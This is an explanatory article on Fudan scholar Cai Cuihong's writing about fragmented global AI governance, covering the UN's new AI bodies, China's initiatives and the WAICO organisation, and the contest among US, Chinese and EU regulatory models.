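# Cai Cuihong on how global AI governance is organised and who writes its rules

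## Cai Cuihong and the diagnosis of a fragmented system

Global AI governance is the set of principles, laws, standards and organisations through which states and others try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Many bodies issue these rules, which overlap but differ in content, membership and force. Scholars call this fragmentation. Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written since 2024 about its causes and how the United Nations and China should respond.

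Cai earned two degrees in biophysics, spent five years in Fudan University's foreign affairs office, and then completed a doctorate in international relations in 2002, according to the university's *CAI Cuihong* (2022). Cai has since written books on the internet in international politics (2003), American information security strategy (2009) and political development in the cyber age (2015). Later articles include *China and Global Cyber Governance* (2018) and, for the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, *US-China Cyber Relations* (2022). Cai works in Fudan's Center for American Studies and its Institute of International Studies, which is a policy-research partner of China's foreign ministry for 2025 to 2027. Cai is also deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which opened on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference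 in Shanghai and acknowledges strong support from the Shanghai municipal government.

### What the main bodies do, and what binds

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, but no such agency exists. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead forecast a "regime complex", meaning several institutions spread within and across different areas of work. The world now has roughly that arrangement.

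The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, also passes resolutions on AI. None of these texts is legally binding. *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (Shen and Chen, 2025), an article on how international and domestic AI law affect each other, divides existing international law into non-binding initiatives, binding regional law, and older treaties in particular fields that apply to AI only indirectly. The best-known binding text is the European Union's AI Act, which applies to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU.

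Technical standards fall in between. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union and the engineers' association IEEE publish specifications that companies may adopt or ignore. Mueller (2026) nonetheless calls standards the dominant way of governing digital technology, because a specification can build a constraint into a product's design or set out how a firm should supervise the systems it runs. A voluntary standard also becomes more influential when a law relies on it. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, reports a talk by Sebastian Hallensleben of JTC 21, the committee that drafts Europe's AI standards. Hallensleben said these standards give developers of high-risk systems a way to comply with EU law.

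### Four barriers

Cai gives the fullest version of this diagnosis in *Empowering AI governance* (2025), an opinion article published in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily* on 5 August. Cai argues that four "structural barriers" stand in the way of governing AI for the public good, and pairs them with four things that China is doing. The same four problems appear in the abstract of *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance* (2025), a journal article published twelve days earlier.

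Fragmentation is the first problem on Cai's list. Cai argues that the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 have each promoted their own ethical principles, which differ in how countries should carry them out, which topics take priority and who may take part. Without unified standards or enforceable frameworks, the norms are inconsistent and states are less able to act together. Cai adds that developed countries dominate these arrangements and often neglect the needs of developing ones, which makes it harder for regulators to recognise one another's rules.

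Cai has a point about mutual recognition, the part of the diagnosis that is easiest to check. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. In SESEC's report, Hallensleben explained that it does not directly suit EU compliance because its risk model and regulatory focus differ from Europe's, so Europe needs standards of its own. A company that already meets the international standard still has more to do before it satisfies EU law. But this mismatch is between an international body and a rich jurisdiction, so the neglect of developing countries does not explain it. Broad membership does not guarantee enforceable rules either, since almost every country belongs to UNESCO and its recommendation is no more enforceable than the G7's code.

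Some writers also dispute that having many bodies is a defect. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI development, and that governments should expand it instead of consolidating it. Jiang (2025), in *分布式 AI 治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), observes, much as Cai does, that governments keep announcing consensus at high-level meetings and little comes of it. But Jiang blames governments' focus on centralised, universal rules based on legislation, which Jiang thinks suit neither the way AI develops nor the incentives of the people who build it. Jiang would rather see many smaller communities, each following common rules and using technical tools to establish trust, with public authorities stepping in against serious harms. If Jiang is right, the unified standards whose absence Cai regrets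 would solve little. Cai does not address this objection in the *China Daily* article.

The second barrier is unequal access to technology. Cai writes that a few countries and large technology companies hold most of the computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people, while many developing countries depend on technology from elsewhere. Training data is unbalanced, and talent flows in one direction. Cai focuses mainly on how this inequality limits the influence of dependent countries, which can contribute little to technical standards and have little say over what international meetings discuss. Cai names two results, "algorithmic dependency" and "data colonialism" (a critics' term for foreign firms extracting data from poorer societies much as empires extracted raw materials).

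That mechanism has some support outside Cai's work. The World Internet Conference (2025), a Beijing-based organisation, found clear gaps between countries in their ability to help write AI standards and in their influence over the results. It listed the absence of the Global South (developing countries as a group) among the challenges. Cai gives no figures in the newspaper article and does not name the "handful of countries" that hold the resources, though China is plainly one of them.

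The third barrier concerns what Chinese scholars of international relations call discursive power, the ability to set the terms in which others must argue. Cai says that multilateral declarations use the language of inclusion and universality but tend to reflect Western ethical frameworks and liberal assumptions, and often ignore the institutions and technical limits of non-Western states. In Cai's view, Western technology companies reinforce this because their products and platforms spread the companies' preferences about norms around the world.

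Cai does not quote a declaration here or point to a clause that a non-Western government could not accept. The abstract of Cai and Yin (2025), in *Cultural and Ethical Foundations of AI Governance Divergence*, says more about what the difference might be. They trace China's approach to Confucian ethics, which puts collective welfare first and expects the government to lead and to earn its standing by performance. They trace the Western approach to liberalism, which puts individual rights first and treats governance as a kind of contract among many parties. In their account, Confucian collectivism favours cooperation and development, liberalism gives a theoretical basis for protecting rights, and a balanced global framework would draw on both. This position is milder than the newspaper article's, which presents the liberal strand only as a bias.

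Weak cooperation among governments, companies, universities and civil society completes the list. More of them now take part, Cai concedes, but most global platforms do not define who is responsible for what or give the participants regular channels for working together. Those outside government often only advise. Cai's example is the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that Canada and France led into being in 2020 to bring governments and experts together. Cai finds its mandate too broad and its procedures too slow for it to form an effective network. (By the time Cai wrote, the partnership had already joined forces with the OECD, in July 2024, so on this one point the system had become slightly less fragmented.)

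The last two barriers are in tension, because Cai argues under discursive power that Western companies shape the world's norms, and under weak cooperation that actors outside government are limited to advisory roles. Both can be true if companies have little formal standing but a great deal of informal influence, and Cai makes a version of that argument in a longer article from the same month. The *China Daily* piece is less even-handed about corporate influence. It treats the influence of Western firms as part of the problem, but counts Huawei and Alibaba's role in forming global AI norms as one of China's contributions.

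### Many centres and unofficial rule-makers

The longer article, *Global AI Governance: Overview, Key Challenges and China's Approach* (2025), runs to thirty pages in *China International Studies*, No. 4. This account relies on its abstract, where Cai describes global AI governance as multilayered and polycentric. "Polycentric", a term the political economist Elinor Ostrom made familiar, means that several centres of decision have overlapping responsibilities and none has final authority. In the Chinese abstract, *全球人工智能治理* (2025), the layers are nested, so national, regional and global rules can all apply to the same AI system.

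Ostrom did not regard polycentricity as a fault, and Cai's abstract uses the word as a description. It lists the faults separately as fragmented rules, concentrated technology and resources, unequal capacity to govern, and diverging narratives about values. This list is nearly the same as the one in *China Daily*, but it omits weak cooperation and makes the ability to govern a separate item. Cai also observes that AI governance is acquiring institutions faster while its rules are fragmenting. On this view, fragmentation accompanies rapid rule-making, which is a different problem from having no rules.

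Cai introduces the term "quasi-governance actors" for technology firms and standards bodies that shape rules without being governments. Cai argues that their rise has redistributed power in the system, while the United States, the EU and China grow further apart in their principles, instruments and aims. Standards bodies can gain power in the way Mueller describes, because whoever writes the specification decides how the technology works before any legislature meets. Countries of the Global South are doubly disadvantaged, since they are weak both in the formal bodies and in the industries that staff the informal ones. Cai says in the Chinese abstract that the gap between them and the leading countries is hardening.

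### The earlier diagnosis of cyberspace

Much of this vocabulary is older than Cai's work on AI. In 2023 Cai and Zhang Luyao, then a doctoral student at Fudan, published *系统性困境与方向选择* ("Systemic predicament and path selection"), an article on why international efforts to govern cyberspace had slowed. They pointed to stalled UN negotiations and the halted US–China dialogue on cybercrime, and identified three trends behind them.

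One trend is the formation of blocs. Some blocs are practical. When the whole world cannot agree on how to prosecute cybercrime, the countries that do agree go ahead, as the parties to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention did and as the Arab League did with its own convention. Other blocs are political and exist to exclude other countries. Cai and Zhang's main example is the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the United States launched in April 2022 and which they call a Western "small circle", although some sixty partners joined it. Another trend is securitisation, which means treating a growing number of technical questions, from standards to supply chains, as matters of national security. Cai and Zhang accept that some of this is reasonable given the rise in attacks, but they object to its spread. The abuses they describe are American, chiefly the blacklisting of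 dozens of Chinese technology companies. The remaining trend is fragmentation, which here covers technical faults that stop networks from connecting, political restrictions such as barriers to cross-border data, and commercial practices such as blocking content by region.

The 2025 texts leave out the causal order in Cai and Zhang's article. Cai and Zhang hold that blocs and securitisation reinforce each other, since states that see threats turn to their allies, and rival alliances make the threats look worse. Both then drive fragmentation, because blocs write rules for themselves and governments put up barriers in the name of security. They also rank the underlying causes. Technical features of the internet, such as the difficulty of tracing an attack, are background conditions and can give states a reason to cooperate. Weak institutions make problems worse but seldom decide their direction.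 Competition between states is the man-made obstacle, and the one that governments most need to bring under control.

In the *China Daily* article two years later, Cai lists fragmentation as the first of four barriers, rather than as the end of a causal chain. Great-power rivalry is no longer listed, and inequality between rich and poor countries, in technology and in the power to define norms, takes its place. The 2023 article had mentioned the digital gap, but as a technical factor that helps blocs to form. Cai does not explain the change, which may partly reflect the occasion, since the later article presents China's offer to developing countries. The change matters for the remedy because training centres and shared software can narrow a gap in technology but do little to reduce distrust between two governments.

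Cai and Zhang continued their collaboration with *Exploring Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (*Journal of International Studies*, No. 2, 2025). The article uses principal–agent theory to analyse AI governance. This theory studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another.

### Have the principles already converged?

On 3 April 2026 a student journalist, Terry Wu, asked Cai whether it is harder for global governance to develop shared ethical standards or to manage the differences between national regulators. Cai answered that managing the differences is harder. In the interview, which Wu published as *AI and New Geopolitics* (2026), Cai says that "a surprising degree of convergence has already emerged" on principles. Through the OECD, UNESCO and the AI Safety Summit, the series of government meetings that began in Britain in 2023, countries have come to share a vocabulary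 of safety, accountability, transparency and human oversight. The difficulties begin when they turn these shared principles into working institutions.

Others had already made this argument. In the same 2023 journal issue as Cai and Zhang's article, Chen Chao and Zhang Xiaoke of the China Investment Corporation, a state fund, found that AI principles in China, the United States and the EU were converging while their laws differed. CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, shows a similar preference for institutions over declarations in *China's vision for global AI governance*.

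Cai's April 2026 position, that a consensus exists and the foundational principles are in place, is harder to reconcile with what Cai wrote in 2025. The *China Daily* article ends with a reference to "a fragmented international consensus", and the abstract in *China International Studies* lists "growing divergence in normative narratives". Cai also used the OECD and UNESCO to illustrate fragmentation in August 2025, but agreement in April 2026.

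Part of the conflict disappears if the agreement is about words. On safety, Cai says in the interview that China often requires providers to clear content and security checks before a full release, the EU works from risks and rights, and the United States deploys first and regulates later. All three governments can endorse a sentence about safe AI without changing their approach, because each decides for itself what safety covers and what it outranks. Cai makes much the same point in saying that the main hurdle is how different systems prioritise and apply the principles. On this reading, the two claims are compatible because countries have converged on terms that Western states and companies did most to supply.

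But if the shared terms carry liberal assumptions that do not suit many of the countries using them, the disagreement over values is only hidden, and the challenge is a lack of ethical consensus after all. If countries really do share the terms, the charge of Western bias loses most of its force. The record of signatures supports the second view. China adopted UNESCO's recommendation along with everyone else, endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, which drew on the OECD's, and signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Cai's stronger complaint is about who takes part in the drafting, since a signature does not prove that a government had an equal hand in it. Including more countries would go some way to answering that complaint.

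In the interview, Cai also returns to competition between states, the cause that Cai and Zhang had put first in 2023 but that was missing from the four barriers. As AI becomes entangled with national security and industrial policy, Cai says, regulatory choices turn into geopolitical moves, and once data flows or semiconductors are at stake "the desire for international alignment vanishes." If this competition is still the main obstacle, a better-designed international body can help only to the extent that the rival powers want it to.

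## The United Nations and China's proposals

Cai wants to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Cai makes the fullest case for this in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, published on the policy website East Asia Forum on 13 September 2024. Cai argues that while governments compete over resources, rules and industries, progress depends on institutions with authority. The UN qualifies because it represents nearly the whole world and already has ways for states to negotiate and coordinate. States could agree on principles there and then fit their own practices and priorities into a common framework. Cai presents much of this as China's belief, but counts it among China's achievements and raises no objection to it. China also supports a network within the UN for sharing data, exchanging technology and setting standards.

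The argument is strongest on membership, since Kenya and Indonesia have a vote in the General Assembly but not in the G7. Its last step is weaker because, by Cai's account in the April 2026 interview, agreeing on principles is easier than managing differences between regulators, and a UN framework of principles would deal with the easier part.

### What the UN has done

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a United States resolution, 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, 78/311, on international cooperation in capacity-building, which means giving countries the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote.

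That September, UN members approved the Pact for the Future and, in an annex called the Global Digital Compact, agreed to create two new bodies. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set out how they would work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They report once a year and do not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss what to do. It held its first session in July 2026.

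Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, finds little of substance in this record. Magliveras argues that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. That is a harsh standard for two bodies in their first year with no mandate to write law. The American vote against even an advisory panel is a bigger problem for Cai's case, which depends on the leading AI powers bringing their disagreements to the UN.

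### From the Initiative to the action plan

China's proposals began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China Social Science Network reprinted commentary on it in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance"), which circulates with the official text. Several of the Initiative's eleven points, such as protecting personal data, avoiding discrimination and keeping AI under human control, would fit into almost any Western document. Cai likewise finds China's position largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI Safety Summit.

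Other points in the Initiative are more distinctively Chinese. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's social system, and that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that block the AI supply chain. This description fits American export controls on advanced chips, though the Initiative does not name the United States. The final point calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports discussion of an international AI body within the UN framework.

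Cai writes that documents such as the Initiative "provide specific technical standards and operational norms", but the official text does not support this. Its most technical passage calls for a system to test and grade risks, "agile governance", and different treatment for different types and levels of risk. It also calls for developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, and their data more accurate. It does not specify which tests to run, what score counts as a failure, or how to assign a system to a risk level, so an engineer could not check a product against it. The Initiative calls on countries to form standards on which they broadly agree, which presents those standards as work still to be done. It is better described as a statement of principles. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the commentators in the Chinese collection,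 praises it for being short and concise, which are reasonable virtues in a document of that kind.

The Shanghai Declaration followed in July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Cai says it develops the Initiative's principles further, emphasising safety, ethics and cooperation that includes companies and other non-state groups. Cai sees the two documents, together with two Chinese position papers on AI ethics and military uses of AI, as a coherent whole in which general principles lead to policies for particular areas.

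China issued the third document, *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) ("Global AI Governance Action Plan"), at the conference on 26 July 2025. It sets out six principles: AI should serve people and do good, respect sovereignty, promote development, remain safe and controllable, be fair and widely accessible, and rest on open cooperation. The plan includes a promise to help carry out the UN's Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact. Its opening points are mostly about economic development. They call for faster construction of digital infrastructure, international platforms for research, lower technical barriers, and wider use of AI in fields such as manufacturing, medicine, farming and poverty reduction.

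### Rule developer and solution provider

In the East Asia Forum article, Cai says that China aspires to two complementary roles. As a "rule developer", it takes part in UN processes and in standards bodies such as ISO. Cai mentions the July 2024 resolution and the Chinese experts on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which produced the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. As a "solution provider", China offers methods of governing that others could adopt. Cai's only examples in the article are testing by level of risk, agile governance and tiered management, which the Initiative had named in the same words but not yet worked out.

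Cai is franker about China's weaknesses here than in the later newspaper article. Cai writes that China can follow a new technology quickly and produce it at scale, but that its AI sector lacks "breakthrough creativity", partly because of how its technology companies raise and make money. Cai put China about ten months behind the United States in the fundamental advances behind large language models. That judgement is now dated, since by August 2026 Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) was describing Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals and linking their quality to Beijing's ambition to set rules for how people use AI.

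The diplomatic weaknesses that Cai describes are more relevant to governance. China worked with European countries on self-driving cars and was Australia's leading partner in AI research, but such research and product work gave it little practice in building institutions. It also lacked technological alliances and rule-making communities. Cai's examples of these are NATO and the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue between the United States, Japan, India and Australia. These are odd models because both are closed groups, and Cai praises China in the same article for not limiting cooperation to members. Cai does not explain how China could gain the influence that such alliances give without copying their exclusiveness.

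A year later, in the journal *Governance*, Cai proposed action along four lines: "capacity building, institutional initiative, standard guidance and collaborative governance". Cai thinks these should help to make AI a public good instead of a tool of geopolitical competition. The *China Daily* article of August 2025 describes what China is doing under each.

Under capacity-building, Cai lists domestic rules and regulatory trials, and help for developing countries that want to set up AI training centres. Chinese companies also provide local training and open-source technology. The institutional work combines the Initiative with regional cooperation in Africa, Latin America and the Arab world, so that more developing countries help set agendas. On standards, China promotes the ideas of a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI through Belt and Road pilot projects and international standards bodies.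 Cai says it draws attention there to transparent algorithms, linguistic diversity, and systems that can work together across cultures. Collaboration means that ministries, companies and universities work together abroad. For example, Chinese researchers advise UNESCO and the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific.

Cai does not say how many centres China has helped to open or name any international standard it has changed, so the article describes the policy's direction better than its results. Cai is open about one motive, writing that the standards work enhances China's "discursive influence". Cai also describes the Initiative as a "normative supplement" to Western-led rules, but goes further in the abstract in *China International Studies*, calling China's approach an "alternative institutional pathway". The difference matters for fragmentation because a supplement could fill gaps in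 the existing rules, while a government that adopts an alternative may end up with rules that its trading partners do not recognise.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Cai's *China Daily* article appeared ten days later and does not mention it. The arguments about WAICO below come from other people, though several are relevant to what Cai wrote about China's earlier proposals.

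Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37. It places sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

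The agreement establishing WAICO was not yet in force at that point. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. The agreement needs three ratifications. Magliveras thinks this low threshold is a risk because WAICO could begin with three members and a quorum of two, which would make it hardly more than a bilateral arrangement.

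WAICO has a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Its mandate covers civilian AI only. By Magliveras's account of the agreement, its functions include:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- building capacity and encouraging joint work on open-source AI
- coordinating members' strategies, rules and technical standards
- promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI

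None of these is a power to impose rules on members, although Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could later produce binding principles.

The Council decides by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough if only 26 members attended and voted. China could therefore be outvoted. It may have more leverage through money than through votes, because WAICO can accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals in addition to members' dues. The Council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's aims.

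WAICO has friendly but loose ties to the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. However, the Initiative had supported discussing a body within the UN framework, and Cai's 2024 article likewise referred to a network inside the UN. WAICO can support the UN's work, but it is outside the UN framework and answers to its own Council.

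### Openness and influence

In the East Asia Forum article, Cai argues that China's documents do not restrict cooperation to members or put China's own interests first, and that this inclusiveness reduces the risk that governance will fragment. The argument suits a declaration, which any government can endorse at no cost, but it is harder to apply to WAICO, which has members, annual contributions and votes.

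Many outside analysts see the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mainly as a source of influence for China. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing has moved from building infrastructure and promoting technical standards to a broader attempt to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that if more countries adopt Beijing's regulatory standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. Veronika Blablová, writing in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, argues that WAICO exists to normalise an alternative to rights-based governance, but adds that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful". Another contributor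 to that collection doubts that an analysis of WAICO should start with norm-setting.

In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects countries that adopt Chinese models, infrastructure and standards to become more closely tied to China, much as they did through the Belt and Road. Chinese companies would gain early access to new markets. Western governments might respond by treating WAICO as a rival technological sphere, which could fragment regulation further and press developing countries to choose a side. The United States already leads a coalition on the other side, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Malaysia have signed up to WAICO. Hao thinks the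 region's governments could benefit from the competition if they avoid relying on one bloc.

Defenders of WAICO can point out that any state may apply to join. Magliveras finds no conditions for membership in the agreement, although the Council must approve each application. Members also commit to making their rules and systems work together, and to convergence with the UN. Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, told Eco-Business that China is genuinely concerned about the digital divide and would welcome American help with training. Xue called the idea that China could use technical assistance to impose its values "a far-fetched fantasy".

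There is also demand for what WAICO offers. Bilal Habib Qazi, a research analyst in Islamabad, wrote in Asia Times (2026) that many developing countries have had few chances to shape AI rules and have good reason to accept an invitation to help write them. China has promised them 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years, and cooperation centres for groups including the African Union and the Arab League. Qazi also sees "conventional" great-power diplomacy in this, and would judge WAICO by whether China delivers the places and centres.

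China can offer genuine help and gain influence at the same time, as Cai's own remark about discursive influence suggests. Xue's reply is about China's motives, but Hao's prediction does not depend on them. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems has a practical reason to buy more of them and to write rules that suit them. WAICO's stated openness is a better answer to the charge that it is an exclusive bloc, but the organisation has not yet attracted a mixed membership. India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders and that observers expect none to join.

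By Cai's own standard, WAICO adds to fragmentation in at least one respect. Cai objected that the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 had different priorities and participants, and SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI. How much this matters depends on which functions WAICO takes up. Training programmes and a technology marketplace would duplicate other bodies' work without creating conflicting laws. Common technical standards could make it easier for 38 countries to recognise one another's rules, but if those standards differed from the EU's, a company in Nairobi or Jakarta that wanted to sell in both markets would have to meet two sets of standards.

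## Who writes the rules: three powers and the companies that build AI

In 2026 Cai published two long articles with conflicting accounts of who makes the rules for AI. In *Triadic Contest* (2026), published in the *Chinese Journal of International Review* on 2 April, Cai describes a struggle between the United States, China and the European Union. In a Chinese article from February, Cai argues that much of the power to shape behaviour online has already passed to the companies and programmers who build AI systems, and that governments regulate too late in the process.

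### Three models of regulation

Cai calls the American model "innovation-first". The government funds research and regulates lightly, and private companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carry American influence abroad. The European model starts from precaution and individual rights. The AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as riskier. Foreign companies follow EU rules to gain access to 450 million European consumers, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect. China's model is "governance-led". The state steers investment towards chosen companies and industries, and treats control over data as a condition of development.

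This three-way comparison improves on Cai and Yin, who contrast China with a single liberal West, because American faith in markets and European precaution have produced very different laws. The later article makes no use of Confucian ethics, which Cai and Yin treat as the basis of China's approach.

Cai is harder on the Western models than on the Chinese one. The American section covers biased healthcare algorithms, copyright disputes and faulty self-driving cars, and the European section covers the lack of a company to rival OpenAI. Cai's criticisms of China are more general, chiefly that self-reliance may cut the country off from foreign research and that its emphasis on sovereignty can complicate work on common standards. Cai presents China's 2023 rules on generative AI as a balance between innovation and accurate, lawful data, without mentioning that they also require content to uphold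 "core socialist values". In the April interview with Wu, Cai concedes that the Western focus on control "captures a real facet of the system", but says it neglects the state's capacity to carry out large projects, such as 4.8 million 5G base stations. That figure is evidence that China can build networks quickly, but it is little help in judging how well China regulates AI.

American policy now fits Cai's label less well. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so it suits a government that prefers not to legislate. But the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors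 to ‘monitor model safety’*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Cai told Wu that the United States tends to "deploy first, regulate later", and it may now be starting to regulate.

*Triadic Contest* is also somewhat dated on American foreign policy because it relies heavily on export controls and alliances from the Biden years. Cai gives a better account in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview that the Fudan center posted in August. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China could build advanced AI, from chip design to memory. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards as a package.

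Cai's description of Europe is more accurate, and the EU's AI Office has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. However, the Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, a duty Cai wrongly assigns to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In China, an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhang Linghan notes on the Chinese news site Huanqiu that it has an article on AI for the first time, which supports basic research and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. This combination of promotion and supervision is close to what Cai describes.

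### Where the three powers compete

Cai identifies four fields in which these models collide.

| Field | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological lead | Keeps its lead in chips and denies China the best ones | Develops its own chips and software | Tries to depend less on others, with a target of 20% of the world chip market by 2030 |
| Rules and standards | Relies on its companies' influence in engineering bodies | Promotes technical and regulatory standards together, led by the state | Turns the AI Act into technical standards |
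| Markets in developing countries | Offers partnerships based on democratic values, often with pressure to avoid Chinese technology | Offers affordable networks and data centres with few open political conditions | Offers help with regulation, often on its own model |
| Military AI | Plans to deploy large numbers of autonomous systems | Modernises its forces while calling for human oversight | Calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons |

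The comparison is weakest on military AI. Cai judges the United States by a weapons programme, Replicator, but China largely by what its defence ministry and diplomats say. On standards, Cai concludes that Western democracies generally keep technical rules separate from political ones, while China unites them. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, Cai describes European standards bodies turning the EU's regulatory priorities into technical specifications, which means Europe also unites the two, though it may differ from China in who directs the work.

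Cai expects this competition to do damage in stages. First, the United States and China build separate technology stacks (chips, cloud services and AI models). Their rules then diverge, companies have to adapt products for each market, and three blocs spend money developing the same things. Finally, countries outside the contest bear costs and risks they did little to create. This returns to the causal order in Cai and Zhang's 2023 article on cyberspace, in which rivalry between states drives fragmentation.

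The most serious harm Cai foresees is to safety. Governments that distrust one another are less likely to agree on how to test powerful models or stop one that is out of control, and the most reckless developer may gain an advantage. Cai doesn't estimate how much money is wasted on duplication, and overstates the separation by calling the American and Chinese stacks "mutually exclusive". In the same article, Cai describes countries from Brazil to Indonesia combining Chinese infrastructure, American cloud services and European-style data protection. In August, Cai told Guancha.cn that Washington might restrict American firms from hosting Chinese models, a restriction that would be pointless if the two stacks were already separate.

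### Managed contest

Cai does not expect the three models to converge. "Managed contest" is Cai's name for the best available alternative, in which the powers go on competing but accept a few common safeguards and keep their rules partly compatible. Cai proposes three safeguards:

- an "algorithmic red phone", an emergency channel for armed forces that rely on AI, modelled on Cold War hotlines
- an international AI Development Fund, perhaps under the UN, to give developing countries access to models and computing power
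- a global registry that would require openness from anyone doing high-risk research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities

Cai presents these as examples, not a complete plan, and some need much more agreement than others. A hotline needs little, but it would work at human speed, and Cai told Wu that drone swarms and missile defences can react faster than people can think. In such cases, Cai says, people exercise control earlier, when they design the system and decide where it may operate. A hotline could help leaders contain an incident after it had begun, but it would probably be too slow to prevent the first exchange.

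The registry would require far more agreement, because states would have to decide which research counts as high-risk. Cai observes that they have no consensus on even basic thresholds, such as how much computing power should trigger concern. Cai does not say who would keep the registry or what would happen to a laboratory that refused to join.

In August, Cai set out a more practical version for the United States and China in *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (2026), a *China Daily* commentary. The two governments would share information and keep emergency channels open for major incidents, especially those affecting hospitals, power grids or banks. They would seek compatible terms, thresholds and procedures for testing large models and classifying accidents. They would also work through the UN to help developing countries, without political conditions. Cai told Guancha.cn that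 cooperation suits risks that meet three conditions: they cross borders, no country can manage them alone, and governments can address them without revealing their most sensitive technology. The last condition would be hard for the AGI registry to meet, because the most important research to register is also what governments and companies most want to keep secret.

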